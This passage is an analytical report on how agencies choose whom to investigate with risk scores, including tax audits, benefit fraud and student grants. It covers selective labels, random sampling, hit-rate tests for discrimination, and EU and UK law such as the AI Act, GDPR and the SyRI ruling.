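When selection is fully automatic, there are no stricter and more lenient officials to compare. The IRS, for example, picks most of its earned income tax credit audits with a single ranking. The number of these audits fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, which might have provided a comparison instead, but the IRS also changed its scoring model in 2024.

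### The hit-rate test for discrimination

Researchers have long used hit rates to test whether officials treat groups alike, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If officials need less evidence to open a case from Group A than from Group B, a larger share of Group A's cases should turn out clean, so a lower hit rate for Group A would be a sign of discrimination. The test is attractive because it needs only the outcomes of investigated cases.

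It can fail in both directions, as in two hypothetical offices. Each investigates 200 people from each group, and the risks given are the true risks.

| Office | Group | Opens cases with a risk of at least | Risk of the people it investigates | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 15% | 100 at 15%, 100 at 25% | 20% |
| First | B | 15% | 100 at 15%, 100 at 75% | 45% |
| Second | A | 10% | 100 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 30% |
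| Second | B | 20% | 100 at 20%, 100 at 40% | 30% |

The first office fails the test even though it applies the same standard to everyone, because Group B happens to include many blatant cases. The second office passes even though it investigates people from Group A at half the risk it requires for Group B. The relevant hit rate is the one for marginal cases, those an official only just decided to open. That rate is 15% for both groups in the first office, but 10% for Group A and 20% for Group B in the second.

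Differences between officials can reveal the marginal cases. Suppose the 200 extra applications Anna opened included 100 from each group, and yielded 10 extra errors in Group A and 25 in Group B. Her marginal hit rates are then 10% and 25%, a sign that she sets a lower bar for opening applications from Group A. This works only if Anna opens every application that Ben would have opened. If Ben follows up tips that she ignores, subtracting his results from hers no longer isolates her extra cases. Arnold and colleagues don't need this condition because they estimate averages for all defendants rather than for marginal ones.

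The test is easier when a system ranks cases by score, because the agency can look directly at the cases just above the cut-off. In Britain, DWP's flags on people aged 55 to 65 were right little more than half as often as its flags on people aged 35 to 44. If that is also true just above the cut-off, the model overstates the older group's risk. If the rates there are equal, the overall gap exists because the older group has fewer obvious cases. Similarly, the equal overall hit rates for UK and non-UK nationals could hide a difference just above the cut-off. DWP's published ratios cover all flagged requests together, so they don't show the rates near the cut-off for either comparison.

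Even comparing hit rates among cases that were only just selected can mislead if the labels are wrong. The IRS counts unanswered audit letters as errors found, so Black taxpayers' lower reply rate raises their recorded hit rate. This could hide a lower threshold for auditing them.

### Whether a fairer algorithm would do as well

Regulators may want to know whether another algorithm could treat groups more equally without making more mistakes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies this trade-off when many outcomes are missing. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no other algorithm is fairer, or more accurate for any group, without being worse on another of these measures. The paper measures fairness by whether groups are flagged equally often, which can be calculated without outcomes, and accuracy by the share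 of wrong decisions in each group.

Researchers can evaluate the current algorithm without assuming anything about how officials chose cases. They count every missing outcome as whatever the algorithm predicted, the assumption most favorable to it. If the algorithm still falls short of the fairness-accuracy frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes really are.

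An office might flag 1,000 claims of the same kind, check 700 and find nothing wrong in 600. Even if all 300 unchecked claims contain errors, flagging this kind of claim is wrong 600 times and not flagging it is wrong only 400 times. If the office had checked only 200 claims and found them all clean, the test would count the other 800 as errors and find no flaw in the algorithm. The test can therefore detect a flaw only where an office has checked more than half of the cases of some kind. It might suit restaurant inspections, but it is no use to a tax office that audits one return in 185.

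The accuracy measure is also a poor fit for investigations, because it treats a missed case and a needless check as equally bad. If fewer than half of the claims of every kind contain errors, the most accurate algorithm flags nobody, and so treats all groups equally. Liu and colleagues are working on other measures. They can already estimate the frontier with any measure if the two conditions for weighting hold, but they warn that "soft information", such as interviews and free-text notes, often violates the first condition. They have not yet applied the method to real cases.

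### What an agency would have to record

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Bounds | The number of cases in each group, how many the agency investigated, and what it found |
| Bounds with a limit on the difference | The same, plus a related outcome that the agency can see for cases it left alone |
| Weighting and imputation | For every case, including those left alone: what officials knew on the day they chose, the score and cut-off, and whether a tip, a theme, a score or a lottery led to the check |
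| Comparing officials | Who screened each case, how it reached them, who investigated it, and which cases they left alone |
| Hit rates of marginal cases | The score and cut-off on the day, each person's group, and the outcome, with unanswered letters counted separately |

Several of these records are lost unless someone saves them at the time. A claims database usually holds a person's current address and income, so a later analyst cannot tell what information the screener had unless the office kept a copy from the day of the screening. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's training data could not have calculated anyone's selection probability from it, even though the city had chosen some of those people at random.

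## Setting aside some investigations for random selection

An agency that picks some cases at random does not have to assume anything about how officials chose the others. Tips, hunches and past selections don't influence the random picks, so those cases represent everyone, including people no official would have picked. However, the agency misses some findings it would otherwise have made, and it checks people whom nobody suspects.

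### The size and cost of a random sample

Suppose an office draws 400 claims at random and finds errors in 40. It estimates an error rate of 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, because

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.029

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The total number of claims does not appear in the formula, so 400 checks tell a city with 30,000 claimants about as much as they tell a country with 3 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. In 2018 the US government asked agencies to estimate their improper payments to within 3 points, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a study of tax audits.

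Suppose the office carries out 10,000 investigations a year, and its model has a hit rate of 30%, so it finds 3,000 errors. If it moves 500 of those investigations to random draws with a hit rate of 10%, it finds 2,850 errors through the model and 50 through the random draws. It loses 100 findings, or about 3%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the office would give up the 500 selected cases that the model ranked lowest. If only 15% of those contained errors, it would lose 25 findings.

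In return, the office learns how much its model misses. If 10% of its 200,000 claims contain errors, there are about 20,000 errors, and the model finds 2,850 of them, or 14%. Allowing for the margin of error, the true share is between 11% and 19%.

### Comparing small groups

A group that makes up 5% of claimants will account for only about 20 of 400 random cases. Even if 10% of its claims contain errors, the office has about a one in eight chance of finding none. The office would need about 8,000 random checks to get 400 cases from this group with a simple lottery. Comparing two groups takes even more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. If the true error rates are 10% and 12%, the office needs about 3,800 random cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

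The office can save most of this effort by giving the small group a higher chance of selection, as long as it records the probabilities.

| | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Drawn by lot | 400 | 400 |
| Selection probability | 40% | 2.1% |
| Errors found | 60 | 40 |
| Each checked claim counts as | 2.5 claims | 47.5 claims |
| Estimated errors | 150 | 1,900 |

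The error rate is 15% in the small group and 10% in the other, a difference of 5 points with a margin of error between 4 and 5 points. Weighted together, they give an overall rate of 10.3%. But an honest member of the small group faces a 40% chance of a check, about 19 times anyone else's. The office could lower the chance in any one year by randomly selecting 100 members a year and pooling four years of results, though it would have to wait longer for an answer.

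According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS cut the annual sample for the National Research Program, its random audits for research, from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 4,000 for 2021. The old samples included more than 2,500 returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, and the new ones include fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margins of error for that group. Elzayn and colleagues pooled five years of these audits to study racial disparities, but five years of the new sample would contain fewer returns claiming the credit than one year of the old. The IRS is exploring ways to supplement the smaller sample with ordinary audits, but this would bring back the problem of selective labels unless the IRS could correct for how it chose those audits.

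### Mixing learning with finding

The simplest design reserves a fixed share of investigations for random selection. For example, an agency might assign 95% of investigations to the cases with the highest scores and 5% by lottery among all cases. The agency can easily explain this to the public and calculate each case's probability of selection.

A lottery can also favour cases with higher scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes this for insurers, who usually investigate the claims with the highest scores. Suppose ten claims arrive and the insurer can investigate only one. The top claim scores 30% and the other nine score 10% each. If the insurer draws in proportion to the scores, the top claim has a 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 25% chance of selection.

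Simulations of insurance fraud show how always investigating the highest-scoring claims can leave a model permanently wrong. Two traits raise the chance of fraud equally, but the insurer starts out believing that one matters twice as much as the other. The most suspicious claims always have both traits at their maximum, so investigating them reveals the traits' combined effect but not how much each contributes. The model still had the wrong values after 1,000 investigations. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores, it saw different mixtures of the traits and the model learned the right values.

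Using proportional draws for every investigation would lower an agency's hit rate. With the ten claims above, the expected hit rate falls from 30% to 15%, because the draw is more likely to pick one of the nine ordinary claims than the suspicious one. The hit rate could fall even further at an agency with thousands of low-scoring cases, so proportional draws are better suited to a small share of its investigations.

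Bandit algorithms adjust the amount of exploration as evidence comes in. They are named after slot machines, because a gambler facing several machines has to decide how often to try an unfamiliar one instead of the best so far. Health researchers have studied them as a way to find COVID-19 cases, for example in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023). In a well-known version called Thompson sampling, an agency would keep a range of plausible error rates for each kind of case. Before each investigation, it would draw one rate at random from each range, then investigate a case of the kind with the highest draw.

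Suppose an office starts with no view about how often either of two kinds of claim contains errors. It then finds 20 errors in 100 checks of the first kind and none in 5 checks of the second. The second kind still has about a 26% chance of getting the next check, because five clean results are weak evidence. After 50 clean results, its chance is below one in 10,000.

The algorithm gives up some findings to gain information that improves later choices, and it stops exploring when the information no longer seems worth the lost findings. This makes it good at finding errors but poor at measuring them across the population. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, Thompson sampling quickly learned which kinds of claims were often fraudulent but did poorly at estimating fraud rates for kinds that were rarely fraudulent. Henderson and colleagues tried a version on census data and found that about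 75% of the estimated selection probabilities were zero, so no weighting could correct the results.

### Simulated audits with IRS data

Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, tested whether the same audits could both collect tax and estimate how much tax goes unreported. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Because it learned the results after a delay, as the IRS does, it chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

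Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, combines certain selection with a weighted lottery. With the settings that found the most tax, it works like this each year:

1. A random forest predicts how much underreported tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The algorithm gives 480 of the 600 audits to the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It sorts the remaining returns into groups with similar predictions and draws the other 120 audits by lot. Groups with higher predictions get more draws, but every group gets some.
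4. It estimates the average underreported tax by weighting each drawn return by the inverse of its selection probability. The 480 certain selections count once each.
5. It adds all 600 results to the training data and refits the model.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predictions (greedy) | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
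| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found about 5% less tax than the greedy method, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditing entirely at random would have found 71% less.

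The greedy method's estimate was biased because the model learned mainly from returns it had picked for their high predictions. It had relatively few ordinary returns to learn from, so its predictions for them were largely extrapolation, and underestimates could go uncorrected. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

But the unbiased estimates were much noisier. Some low-risk returns had a tiny chance of selection, so each one drawn had to represent many others. The typical error in a single year, including both bias and noise, was 34% for adaptive bin sampling, 21% for the greedy method and 10% for the model trained on data that included a random tenth. On this evidence, the last method would be best for an agency that needed an estimate only for this year. The researchers reject it for most public uses because its bias has no guaranteed limit. More audits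 reduce noise but may not reduce bias. If the IRS ran 24 times as many audits, roughly the size of its old research sample, the 31% spread would fall to about 6%.

The greedy method did surprisingly well at finding unpaid tax despite its feedback loop. The researchers suggest that tax returns vary so much, and change so much from year to year, that even the top of the ranking included a variety of cases. They warn that this may not happen in a larger population. They also found that fitting a model only to random audits brought in $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than fitting it to selected audits as well. This supports TIGTA's recommendation that the IRS learn from closed audits, provided it corrects for how it chose them. The simulations assumed that every audit costs the same, but audits of rich people cost far more.

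The IRS now combines the two aims in its research sample. For tax year 2021 it drew 1,500 returns with every return having some chance of selection, and added 2,500 that AI models rated likely to yield a large change. It dropped the old sampling method after 2019 without having evaluated the new one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had documented most of how the models work by August 2025, but had paused work on a process for validating them a few months earlier. It also reports that the division responsible has since lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

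### Hiding why the office chose a case

Investigators may check a case more thoroughly if they know a model flagged it, and skim it if they know it was chosen at random. Suppose 20% of flagged claims and 10% of random ones contain errors, so the model is twice as good as random selection. If investigators catch 90% of the errors in flagged claims but only 60% in random ones, they record error rates of 18% and 6%, and the model appears three times as good. The office can prevent this by mixing the cases in one queue, with the same forms and time allowance, and not showing investigators the scores. DWP tries to do this with its random sample.

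Random cases also need a thorough check, which can give them away. German tax staff normally check only the points that the risk software flags. Since 2016 the law has also required officials to examine enough randomly drawn returns in full, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state court of audit Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz. An examiner told to check everything will guess that the return was random. The tax office could order full examinations of some flagged returns, which would disguise the random ones and make the hit rates of the two groups comparable. Bavaria's finance ministry considered special quality teams for random cases but dropped the idea, according to the state's court of audit, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof. The ministry said that no German state had evidence that such teams improved the work. The teams would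 also have known that all their cases were random.

The office should log each draw and its probability before anyone opens the file. A drawn case stays in the random sample even if the model also flags it, since removing such cases would make claimants look more honest than they are. Staff must not swap a difficult case for an easier one. The office also needs to keep test cases separate from training cases, because a model does better on cases it has learned from. The office could use each year's random cases for testing and release them for training once the next sample is complete.

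An agency with many old, selective checks may be able to reuse some of them in a new sample. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) presents a method that keeps as many old checks as possible, dropping some and adding new ones until the sample represents the population on recorded characteristics. But if tips led to the old checks, they may still be unrepresentative in ways the records don't show.

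### Objections to checking people at random

Most random checks fall on honest people. In the office with 10,000 investigations, 450 of the 500 people drawn at random would have nothing wrong. If the model had chosen the 500 people, about 350 would have been honest, so random selection adds about 100 to the roughly 7,000 honest people the office already investigates each year. It also spreads the burden more evenly. If there are 200,000 claimants, each has a 1 in 400 chance of a random check, whereas a model may pick the same kinds of people every year.

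Random selection burdens people equally only if each person, rather than each form, has the same chance of being drawn. Otherwise, someone who files 12 declarations a year would be about 12 times as likely to be checked as someone who files one, and poorer people on means-tested benefits often file more. The office can correct this by giving each of the 12 declarations a chance of about 1 in 4,800, which adds up to about 1 in 400 over the year. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) similarly concludes that frequent travellers should face a lower chance of a security check on each trip.

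The objection is stronger when the check is harsher. Few people would accept a lottery that sent inspectors to count toothbrushes or stopped a family's income until the family found its paperwork. But 70% of the people this model flags are also honest, so a check too harsh for a random claimant is hard to justify for them too. The best reply is to make the check lighter by continuing payments, asking only for documents the office can't get elsewhere, and letting people correct small mistakes without a penalty.

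An office can also check its own records first and save full investigations, which are more intrusive, for some of the cases. Suppose it compares 1,000 random claims with payroll data and finds 120 that look wrong. It fully investigates those 120 and confirms 90 errors. It also fully investigates 100 of the other 880, chosen at random, and finds 5 errors, which suggests about 44 among the 880. It therefore estimates 134 errors in the 1,000 claims after 220 full investigations instead of 1,000. The true number among the 880 could be anywhere from about 14 to 99.

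Officials can use some powers only if they have grounds to suspect a particular person, and random selection doesn't provide those grounds. An agency can still select cases at random for steps that don't require suspicion, such as comparing a claim with records it already holds.

Random checks may also deter wrongdoing. If people know that the agency never investigates cases like theirs, some may stop complying. Henderson and colleagues point out that if everyone has some chance of an audit, no one can be certain of avoiding one, but they did not model deterrence, and the evidence on whether audits deter evasion is mixed. An agency can publish the size of its random sample without helping anyone avoid selection.

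Random selection can also protect informants. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies a scheme that sometimes audits a random target and otherwise audits the one with the most reports against it. An audited company then cannot be certain that an employee reported it. But if only a small share of audits are random, the company can still make a good guess about whether someone did.

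### Where random selection is unsuitable

Police should not stop people in the street at random to improve their data. The stop itself does the harm, and officers can't reduce it by checking records first. In the United States, they generally need reasonable suspicion to stop someone. There is also no list of passers-by to draw from, so in practice officers would stop whomever they noticed. Even truly random stops would reveal little about rare offences. If one person in 1,000 carries an illegal weapon, officers would find about three weapons in 3,000 stops, with a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. Police forces can learn more from victim surveys, and they can randomise where they send patrols without stopping anyone, as the Los Angeles trial did with its maps.

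Child protection is another difficult case, because an investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. A hotline could limit random selection to borderline calls, where workers disagree about whether to investigate. That would show how often workers miss harm in those calls, but not in the ones they confidently screen out.

### Errors that random checks repeat

Random investigations show outcomes for cases the algorithm would not have selected, but the agency must still decide what to look for. Elzayn and colleagues fitted a model of overclaimed credits to random audits, and in simulation it still produced a large racial gap in audit rates.

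Random selection does not make investigators more accurate either. The IRS adjusts the results of its random audits for errors it thinks examiners missed, which nearly doubles its estimate of the tax individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. Investigators' prejudice can also distort the results. If 10% of claims in each of two groups contain errors but investigators record 12% in one and 8% in the other, a larger random sample will only make those wrong figures more precise. An agency can look for such differences by giving some random files to two investigators separately, with names and other identifying details removed from one copy.

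## Law, auditors and outside access

An agency can run random checks and still withhold most of the results, as DWP did. Judges, regulators, auditors and journalists can press an agency to explain its selection algorithm, but they have different powers and look for different things. Few of them have asked for the records that would reveal a feedback loop.

### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life. The court was one of the first to stop a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

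SyRI let the tax authority, welfare bodies, municipalities and the police pool their data. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a foundation replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a list of risk indicators. It then sent the suspicious cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them further. The government kept the indicators secret apart from a few examples, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year.

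Six organisations, including a large trade union, sued the state. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and weighed it against the intrusion on people's privacy. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 broad categories of data, which covered almost any personal information. Nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or reported them as a risk, and the state had not assessed the privacy risks of each project. The court also warned that SyRI could pick people out because of low income or an immigrant background, and noted that the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and could hardly have done so because the state hadn't told even the judges how the risk model worked.

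The ruling applied only to the SyRI legislation. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system, which seems to have found little fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that a similar system might survive a legal challenge if the state were more open about it. Rotterdam continued to rank its welfare recipients until 2021.

Because the court decided the case on the law behind SyRI, neither side had to produce the results of investigations. Greater openness would have answered the court's main objection, but it would not have shown whether SyRI was sending investigators back to the same districts because they had found fraud there before.

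### Which systems the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and allows others, which it classes as high-risk, under conditions that include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Only the uses on its list count as high-risk. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave examples of uses that belong on the list. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators are likely to follow them.

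| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent | High-risk, even if a caseworker makes the decision |
| Picks tax returns for an administrative audit | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| Predicts where and when burglaries will happen, without profiling individuals | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| Predicts that a person will commit a crime, from profiling alone | Banned |
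| Helps police assess a person's risk of offending when verifiable facts already link them to a crime | High-risk |
| Ranks restaurants or workplaces for inspection | Not on the list |

The models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam would therefore be high-risk. The European Commission reasons that a flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal, and that adding a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

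The EU AI Act's ban on predicting individual crime is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it covers predictions based solely on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person from their data, or on a personality assessment. It does not cover administrative offences, forecasts about places, or tools that support a human judgement already based on verifiable facts. A list of likely offenders like Chicago's could breach the ban if police relied on the score alone. The ban took effect in February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced enforcement, the Forum reports.

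PredPol's forecasts would fall outside both the ban and the high-risk rules if they used no personal data. Most of the research on runaway feedback loops is about this kind of system.

Most of the rules also don't apply to tax authorities. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* excludes their administrative work from the law enforcement category, although a tool that looks for tax crimes could still fall within it. The European Commission excludes tax remission from the benefits category. A European version of the American earned income tax credit would be a borderline case, since it would pay money to poor families through the tax system.

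A summary on Mondaq lists a tax authority's tool for assessing all taxpayers' returns as an example of banned "social scoring". But the ban applies mainly when the data come from an unrelated part of people's lives or the treatment is out of proportion to what they did, so it does not rule out using tax records to choose whom to audit.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as benefit models, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Under the act as adopted in 2024, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

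### The duty to deal with feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

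To comply, a benefits office that retrained its model would have to identify which training cases the model had selected, check whether they had distorted the scores, and correct any distortion, for example with random checks or weights. The article does not prescribe a method, so an office could comply on paper by describing the risk and promising to monitor it.

The article also leaves it unclear which systems "continue to learn". A model that updates itself after every investigation clearly does. Rotterdam's staff refitted their model once a year. Annual refitting feeds a model's selections back into its data just as daily updating does, so regulators should reject any argument that each version is a finished product.

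Article 10 also helps, because it requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This applies whether or not the system keeps learning. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will score. The childcare benefits model and Rotterdam's model would both have struggled to meet that standard, since their training data came largely from selected cases. Neither article clearly covers the feedback loop that arises when an agency evaluates its model only on the cases the model picked.

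*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. A single test before release cannot detect a shift that the model has not yet caused. The act requires monitoring after release, which could detect it, but a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes sensitive operational data held by police. Records of where officers went could well fall under that exclusion. Agencies that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but a feedback loop that works through annual retraining would take years to show up.

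Some public authorities will have to register their high-risk systems in a public database, described in *Chapter VIII*. Outsiders will then be able to see that a system exists, which they often had to discover for themselves in the cases described earlier.

### Data protection law and automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Agencies usually reply that their algorithms only suggest cases and that an official decides.

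The SyRI court partly rejected that reply. It held that sending a risk report about someone affected them significantly, even though the report had no legal effect of its own. It did not decide whether SyRI had breached Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws heavily on it. A benefits office that investigated nearly everyone above a cut-off might now fall under Article 22, but the article lets national law authorise such decisions if that law provides safeguards. Britain loosened its own version of the rule in 2025.

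These rules give a person ways to contest a decision but do little to reveal a feedback loop, which shows up only across many cases, including those of people the agency never contacted. The GDPR can even hinder checks, because it restricts the collection of data on ethnicity and health. The AI Act lets developers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawyers are still unsure how the two laws fit together.

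Discrimination law offers a better way to get evidence. Under European law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the agency can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. To show that a risk score is appropriate, an agency should have to prove that it finds more wrongdoing than a simpler or fairer method would. The agency would need a random comparison group to prove this.

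### Auditors in Britain and the United States

British government departments must publish a record of any algorithm that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers a tool's purpose, data and risks. Departments can leave out sensitive details, as DWP did with the training data for its advances model.

The National Audit Office can see information that the public can't, but it mostly examines whether departments spend money well, and it has not published a test for feedback in DWP's models.

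The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits but appear to break the rules, for example because they hold too much in savings. An independent reviewer must report on whether DWP uses this power lawfully and whether it helps to find incorrect payments. The reviewer could ask DWP to check some randomly chosen accounts that the banks did not report, which would show how much the banks' checks miss. The review does not cover DWP's machine-learning models.

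American auditors have come closest to finding a feedback loop. GAO and TIGTA can examine selection methods that the IRS keeps confidential. In a warning about unanswered audit letters, GAO described how a loop could arise but did not measure it.

Federal agencies must also follow guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, they must test the system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that had also told agencies to look for and reduce discrimination. The 2025 guidance does not require a random comparison group. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, and an agency could argue that choosing a tax return for audit is not such a decision.

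### The audits of Dutch student grants

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students who received a higher grant because they said they lived away from their parents. Officials used the scores to decide whose address to check. The algorithm was a simple set of rules that awarded points for vocational education, youth, and living close to one's parents. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and a student with 60 or more counted as high-risk.

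The first audit began after people raised concerns about students with a migration background. DUO asked the national statistics office for the number of students of each origin, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, analysed the totals in 2023. Totals were enough because the score depended only on education, age band and known distance. These have 160 possible combinations, and students with the same combination got the same score. An auditor who knows how many students of each origin have each combination can work out how often the rules flagged each group without seeing individual files.

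Students with a non-European background were more likely to have the combinations that scored highly. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues then tried to find the disparity without data on origin. Their method starts with all students in one cluster, splits it in two, and keeps splitting whichever cluster varies most in how often the algorithm flagged its members. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers used 80% of the data to form the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the differences between them could be chance. For 2014 they found three clusters among 214,599 students:

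| Typical students | Number | Flagged as high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If the algorithm flagged students of every origin at the same rate within each cluster, these figures would mean that it flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others. The real gap could be larger, because the clusters combine students with quite different scores.

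The method depends on data on origin more than it seems to. The researchers clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined the score, so the clusters largely reproduced the rules. An official who read the rules would already know that they singled out vocational students living near their parents. Only the statistics on origin showed that these students often had a migration background. The method should be more useful for a complicated model, where reading the model doesn't reveal who gets high scores.

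Neither audit could establish how often the flags were wrong. DUO had checked only about 1% of the students in the two years studied (3,179 of 298,882), so the researchers compared flagging rates instead. A training loop is unlikely here, because officials wrote the rules rather than fitting them to results. The AI Act may not cover a system like this, because its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, but Holstege and colleagues list it among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling.

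### What each form of access can establish

In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher tested how reliable outside audits are when auditors receive poor data. They built models that predicted reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and health insurance coverage among 221,702 people in New York. They then repeatedly audited the models for racial gaps, varying the kind and amount of data.

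Totals by group worked well for the auditors, and adding random noise to protect privacy rarely misled them as long as the totals covered more than 5,000 people. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on such totals to assess the childcare benefits model, and its assessment later served as evidence of discrimination in proceedings against the government.

Small samples of individual records were riskier. In one test, the model's true racial gap was 7 percentage points, but more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did a quarter of samples of 500. Leaving out one important input could also mislead auditors who had to run the model themselves. Auditors who had to rebuild the model because they had no access to it needed much more data for equally reliable results.

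In these simulations, the auditors knew the true outcome for everyone in their data. An auditor of a selection algorithm usually knows the outcome only for the cases the agency investigated, so even complete access to the agency's files can leave the false positive rate unknown.

| Form of access | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or model only | French family benefits score | Which characteristics raise a score, and by how much | How many people this affects, and whether the flags are right |
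| Totals by group | Student grants, first audit | How often the algorithm flags each group | Disparities in groups nobody thought to count |
| Agency runs outsiders' tests | Amsterdam | Any figure the outsiders request | Whether the agency ran the tests correctly on the right data |
| Individual records with scores | Student grants, second audit | Unexpected patterns, and the effect of a different cut-off | Outcomes for people nobody checked |
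| Several years of records, with reasons for selection and random cases | None of the cases described here | Whether the model's own selections changed its later scores | Errors that investigators make in every kind of case |

Amsterdam's approach is a reasonable compromise when privacy law prevents a city from handing over files. The journalists chose the tests, and the applicants' records never left the city. But the journalists could not look through the data for things they had not thought to ask about, and they had to trust the city's account of which data it had used. The city could reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor rerun some of the tests on site.

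### Whether officials follow the score

Agencies often point to human review as the safeguard, so it matters how reviewers respond to scores. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too much on a risk score or look for patterns they already know. It recommends that agencies test how staff use these tools as well as their accuracy.

Experimental evidence on how people respond to algorithmic advice is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not appear in the third, with 1,345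 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

A technical fault at the Allegheny County child maltreatment hotline caused the system to show wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Those workers had other information about each call, but a reviewer who sees only the file used to calculate the score has less chance of noticing a mistake.

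Even excellent reviewers cannot fix the problem of selective labels, in which an office learns outcomes only for the cases its model chose. Suppose 1,000 of an office's 10,000 claims contain errors, and its model flags 500 claims, 150 of which contain errors. A perfect reviewer clears the 350 correct claims and protects those claimants from a wrong decision, but never sees the other 9,500 claims, which contain the remaining 850 errors.

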